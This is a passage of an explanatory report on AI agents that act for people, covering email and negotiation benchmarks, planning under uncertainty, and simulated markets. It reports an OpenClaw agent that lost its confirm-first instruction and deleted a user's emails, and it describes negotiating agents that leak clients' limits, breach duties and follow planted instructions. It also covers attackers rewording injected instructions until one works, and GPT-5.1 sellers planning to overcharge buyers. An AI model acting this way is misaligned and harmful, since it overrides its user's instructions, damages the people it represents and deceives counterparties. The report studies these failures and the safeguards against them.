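Mail software can't detect these mistakes either, because it accepts a message to the wrong person without an error. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 tasks involving email, calendars and contacts. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed only 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its commands ran without an error. Some tasks required functions that the agents didn't have, but leaving those tasks out lowered its score to 28.3%. The benchmark measures incomplete work as well as wrong actions, so most of these failures may have harmed no one. But they show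 that an agent can't use "message sent" as evidence that it sent the right message.

Holding back a message can cause a loss too. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test in a simulated organization, some agents passed private details to the wrong people. The paper also reports 573 failed checks where an agent waited past a known deadline, and 108 where it had prepared an answer or a file but never sent it. If a bid is due at noon, an hour's delay on outgoing mail could lose the contract, so urgent messages need a quicker review.

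### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to a real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue's account of watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" instead. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails and Yue had to stop it in person after remote attempts failed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete the emails.

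In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says the inbox was apparently too large for the model's context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. OpenClaw made room by compressing the earlier part of the session and lost the instruction to ask first. Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could easily find.

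An instruction to confirm before acting works only as long as the agent remembers it. Google's servers enforce Gmail permissions, so these work even if the agent forgets its instructions. If the agent had lacked permission to bypass the trash, Yue would have had 30 days to restore any messages it deleted. A limit of 20 deletions an hour, enforced outside the agent, would also have given Yue plenty of time to reach the computer.

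## What changes when another person decides the outcome?

Little and Thiebaux's test assumes that the chance of each outcome stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. A flat tire, for example, doesn't become more likely because the driver has planned on not getting one. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) describes the usual model, in which an outcome's probability depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

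People have aims, remember what happened before and notice patterns. A seller may learn how a buyer's agent reacts to a refusal and then refuse more often. The chance that the seller agrees therefore depends on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do after a refusal.

### When trying again is enough

Nondeterministic planners, such as MyND, work without probabilities. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, define two kinds of solution:

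- A policy is strong if every run that follows it reaches the goal, whichever outcomes occur.
- A policy is strong cyclic if, from every state it may lead to, the agent can still reach the goal by continuing to follow it.

The clumsy robot arm's policy of picking up the block and trying again is strong cyclic but not strong, because the arm could in principle drop the block forever. With a 25% chance of a slip, the probability of dropping it forever is zero. Aminof and colleagues explain that when the goal is only to reach some state, a strong cyclic policy succeeds with probability 1 whatever the probabilities of the outcomes, as long as every listed outcome has some chance of happening.

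Without probabilities, the fairness assumption serves the same purpose. Strictly, it applies only to endless runs. It says that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. If a prankster knocks the block away on every attempt, the assumption is false and the arm never finishes. A strong policy would still work, because it never revisits a state and so reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps. But many tasks have no strong policy. The arm's task has none because any attempt to put the block down may fail.

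Fairness in this sense is weaker than randomness. Suppose an agent needs two approvals in a row from a manager who alternates between yes and no. Both answers keep occurring, so the fairness assumption holds, but the agent never gets two approvals in a row. If the manager tossed a coin each time, the agent would eventually get them. Aminof and colleagues show that fairness and randomness can lead to different results in this way when the goal concerns the order of events.

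### Some outcomes by chance, others by choice

Many tasks involve both luck and an opponent. Geffner and Geffner (2018), in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, let the modeler label each action fair or unfair. In their example, an agent must cross from the left column of a small grid to the right column, where an opponent can block the way. When the agent moves up or down, chance decides whether it travels zero, one or two cells. The opponent chooses its own moves but can move only one cell per turn. The agent keeps moving until it gets away from the opponent, then crosses. If the opponent could also choose how far the agent moved, it could keep the agent in place forever.

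A simple procedure checks whether a policy works in such a mixed problem:

1. Mark every goal state.
2. Mark a state if the policy's action there is fair and at least one of its outcomes has a mark.
3. Mark a state if the policy's action there is unfair and all of its outcomes have marks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add no more marks. The policy works if every state it can lead to has one.

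A four-state example from Rodriguez and colleagues shows that it matters which action is fair. The example is like a refund desk where an agent calls, reaches one of two clerks and asks for its money. The clerk either pays or sends the agent back to the start.

| Who assigns the clerk | How the clerks answer | Does the agent eventually get its refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fairly | Yes |
| An opponent | Fairly | Yes |
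| Chance | As opponents | Not necessarily |
| An opponent | As opponents | Not necessarily |

Rodriguez and colleagues also allow an assumption that holds only while the agent avoids certain other actions. For example, an agent that answers a queue of complaints will eventually empty it, unless its replies keep bringing in new complaints.

### A buyer who offers more after every refusal

An opponent can cause a loss even when the agent is certain to reach its goal. Suppose a buyer's agent wants a part that costs 150 elsewhere. It offers a seller 100 and expects the seller to accept, because 90% of past sellers did. After each refusal it replans and offers 10 more, up to 150. If each offer had a 90% chance of being accepted, the agent would pay about 101 on average. But a seller who has noticed the rule refuses five times and gets 150, so the buyer loses the 50 it expected to save.

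This problem is uninteresting by Little and Thiebaux's test because it has no dead end. The agent's rule is even a strong policy, since the agent gets the part after at most six offers whatever the seller does, but a strong policy doesn't guarantee the price.

The seller gains because the buyer replans. After a refusal, offering 110 always looks better than paying 150 elsewhere, so the seller has no reason to believe that the buyer will leave. If the buyer could instead commit to a single offer, a seller who knew this and whose costs were just under 100 would accept it.

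| Buyer's policy | Average price if sellers answer by chance | Price if the seller knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 10 more after each refusal | 101 | 150 |
| Make one offer, then buy elsewhere | 105 | 100 |

The single offer is better if more than about 7% of sellers know how the agent works. That share is likely to grow, because sellers can learn the rule from earlier deals. The 90% acceptance rate would then fall.

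The agent could also learn from refusals. Suppose it starts out 5% confident that this seller knows the rule. A seller who knows the rule is ten times as likely to refuse as one who doesn't, so the agent's confidence should rise to 34% after one refusal and 84% after two. An agent that still puts the chance of acceptance at 90% on the third offer has ignored this evidence.

Software can detect such patterns too. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes an earlier algorithm that classifies an opponent's concessions as speeding up, slowing down or steady, and adjusts its own concessions to match.

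Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, measured how much a fixed rule gives away. Simulated buyers had secret budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. In round $t$ of at most $T$, a buyer with budget $\theta$ and opening offer $o_1$ offered

$$o_t = o_1 + (\theta - o_1)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the offers rise. From the offers and their timing, three machine-learning programs estimated the budget to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would have worked in about 10%.

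Adding random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, cut the programs' success to between 33% and 40%. It also lowered the share of successful negotiations from 97% to 90% and made them about 43% longer. The programs had trained only on the fixed rule, so programs trained on noisy offers might do better.

### Indifferent people, helpers, competitors and attackers

How much the agent's policy affects another person's reply depends on what that person wants:

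| The other person | What decides the reply | How the agent can plan |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Their own affairs | Treat the reply as chance |
| Cooperative | A wish to help | Include their help as a possible way to recover |
| A competitor | Their own gain | Ask what they would do if they knew the policy |
| An attacker | A wish to harm or control the agent | Prepare for the worst reply they could give |

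The drivers who took parking spaces in the Melbourne simulation mostly weren't reacting to the car that was looking for one, so the replanner could treat what they did as random. The 20 cars that headed for one address were competing unintentionally.

Cooperative people can help an agent recover from what would otherwise be a dead end. Amazon's support staff did this when they found a snapshot that their customer couldn't see. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of sending a confidential file to the wrong client, and nine clients in ten would delete it unread if asked. Asking cuts the chance of a leak to 0.2%, even though the agent can't take the message back. If the wrong recipient is a business rival, the agent shouldn't count on that help.

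Attackers' behavior is the hardest to model as random, because they can study the agent first. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can keep changing the wording until one version works. If an agent resists each attempt 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The successful version may work on every other copy of the agent, so the agent's past success rate is a poor predictor of whether it will resist the next attack.

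### What the test would need from game theory

Little and Thiebaux wrote their test for chance events. When another person decides the outcome, a developer can use game theory to model each side's aims and look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. But the developer may still want to know whether a simple planner is good enough before building a full model of the game.

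A test for that could resemble the value of the stochastic solution. Let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ when the other person behaves according to $\sigma$, and let $r(\pi)$ be how that person would behave if they knew $\pi$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy of an agent that treats past replies as chance, its loss is

$$J\big(\hat\pi, r(\hat\pi)\big) - \min_{\pi} J\big(\pi, r(\pi)\big)$$

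For the buyer, this is 150 − 100 = 50. If the other person is indifferent, $r(\pi)$ is the same for every policy, and only the ordinary risk from chance remains.

Working out $r(\pi)$ requires knowing what the other person wants and how much of the agent's behavior they can see. The minimum applies only if the agent can commit to its policy, which an agent that always replans can't do.

Even with all this information, a game-theoretic prediction may be wrong about the people or programs on the other side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared nine language models with a calculable equilibrium in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, where only the buyer knew how high demand would be. Perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before subtracting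 the cost of delay, which took 21% to 34% of those gains. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did.

How buyer and seller split the gains depended heavily on which company's models were negotiating. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. When top models from different companies negotiated, swapping which one was the seller moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. An acceptance rate measured against one company's agent may therefore be a poor guide to how often another company's agent will accept.

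An agent's manner can also change the replies it gets. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzes a large competition between AI negotiators. It reports that warmth was important to success, while dominant agents tended to get more for themselves from the deals they made.

### Do language models exploit what they know?

The seller in the bargaining example recognizes the buyer's weakness and uses it. In a study from May 2026, language models managed only the first part. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, warranty and delivery. Each side had private priorities. In some conditions, one or both sides also received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. There were 100 trials per condition, scored from 0 for a deal no better than walking away to 1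 for an agent's ideal deal:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the extra information, the buyer did better. The seller's score fell, but the drop was small enough to be chance. The informed agents understood what they read, since by the middle of the negotiation they identified the other side's priorities in their reasoning with about 70% accuracy. But sellers tended to concede what buyers wanted without asking for anything in return.

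The final price followed the first price anyone proposed much more closely than it followed either side's priorities. Making both agents write down a trade before each offer didn't help. When both sides were informed, this requirement raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

A seller like this might never have exploited the buyer's rule. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) likewise found that models don't use an information advantage as game theory predicts. But after training to get better deals, the smaller model Qwen3-8B bargained harder and less honestly. The models in the car study date from 2025, and sellers have a reason to train better ones. A buyer therefore shouldn't rely on sellers' models staying so accommodating.

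Weaker negotiators may also lose money without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a marketplace in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Two of its four versions used only the Opus model, and two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) adds that the people represented didn't notice the difference, so they had no reason to change their agent or its instructions.

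### When the other side uses everything the agent reveals

Liu tested agents against a counterparty that does exploit what it learns. The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, such as refunds, medical bills and private sales, in which an agent negotiates for a client. The counterparty is a program with fixed rules that improves its offer if the agent shows relevant evidence or takes the case to a higher level. If the agent reveals the client's limit, the program offers that amount and no more.

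A careful agent with hand-written rules got the right result without breaching its duties to the client in 92% of the test scenarios. It obtained 70% of the possible gain above the client's limit. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the gain fell to zero. Two agents that conceded a fixed share each time, without showing evidence or going to a higher level, succeeded in 13% and 15% of scenarios.

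The 17 open-weight language models each succeeded in between 6% and 75% of negotiations and revealed the client's limit in between 2% and 80%. One agent asked a broadband company for $165 but mentioned that its client would settle for $145, and it got $145. Reaching a deal wasn't good evidence of success, because 48% of the agreements involved a breach of duty.

An opponent can also falsely claim that the agent has reached a dead end. In some scenarios, a company said its offer was final and nobody else could review the case, although someone could. The models asked for a review anyway in 56% of these cases. An agent that believed the company would have stopped negotiating or accepted a worse deal.

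Planted instructions did more damage than any other change in what the counterparty said. They raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, and individual models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. False deadlines had almost no effect.

Liu's counterparty is harsher than most current models, and the benchmark didn't include the leading commercial models. The results show what a determined opponent could gain rather than what agents lose in ordinary negotiations.

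### Sellers who know more than their customers

A car owner may hear a noise in the engine without knowing whether it needs a cheap or an expensive repair. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets where buyers face this uncertainty, with four sellers and four buyers, all run by GPT-5.1. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, which make up half of the total. An expensive repair costs 6 and fixes everything. A successful repair is worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6.

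In one version, sellers had to charge for the repair they actually did. Sellers without a stated objective asked an average of about 4 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one. They made a profit of about 2 on the cheap repair and 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to sell everyone the cheap repair. A buyer who expected this would earn 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average and should have stayed out, but all the buyers bought.

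Sellers told to maximize their own profit charged about 5 and 9 and earned 3 either way, so they had nothing to gain from the wrong repair. An honest seller at these prices would have left the buyer with 3 on average, but nobody bought. The buyers looked at the prices and ignored the sellers' incentives. Yet these sellers mostly planned to cheat as well, so a buyer who trusted them because of their incentives would also have been wrong.

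Erlei and Meub then let the same agents trade for 16 rounds without the rule about charges. Prices fell, and from the fourth round on almost every buyer bought. Sellers told to maximize profit still nearly always planned to do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. When buyers could recognize individual sellers, the four buyers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when they couldn't and $102 if they had all stayed out. The sellers chose to cheat, whereas going back to the same sellers would make sense if their honesty were a matter of luck.

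Reputation did not reliably protect buyers, because the result reversed when sellers had no stated objective. In that case, buyers earned $184 when they could recognize sellers and $103 when they couldn't.

A liability rule that required sellers to solve the buyer's problem worked better. Every buyer entered the market, even in a single round. Most sellers still overcharged when they could, unless their instructions told them to consider the buyer. But profit-maximizing sellers charged an average of 8, and at that price a buyer was certain to keep 2, more than the 1.6 from staying out.
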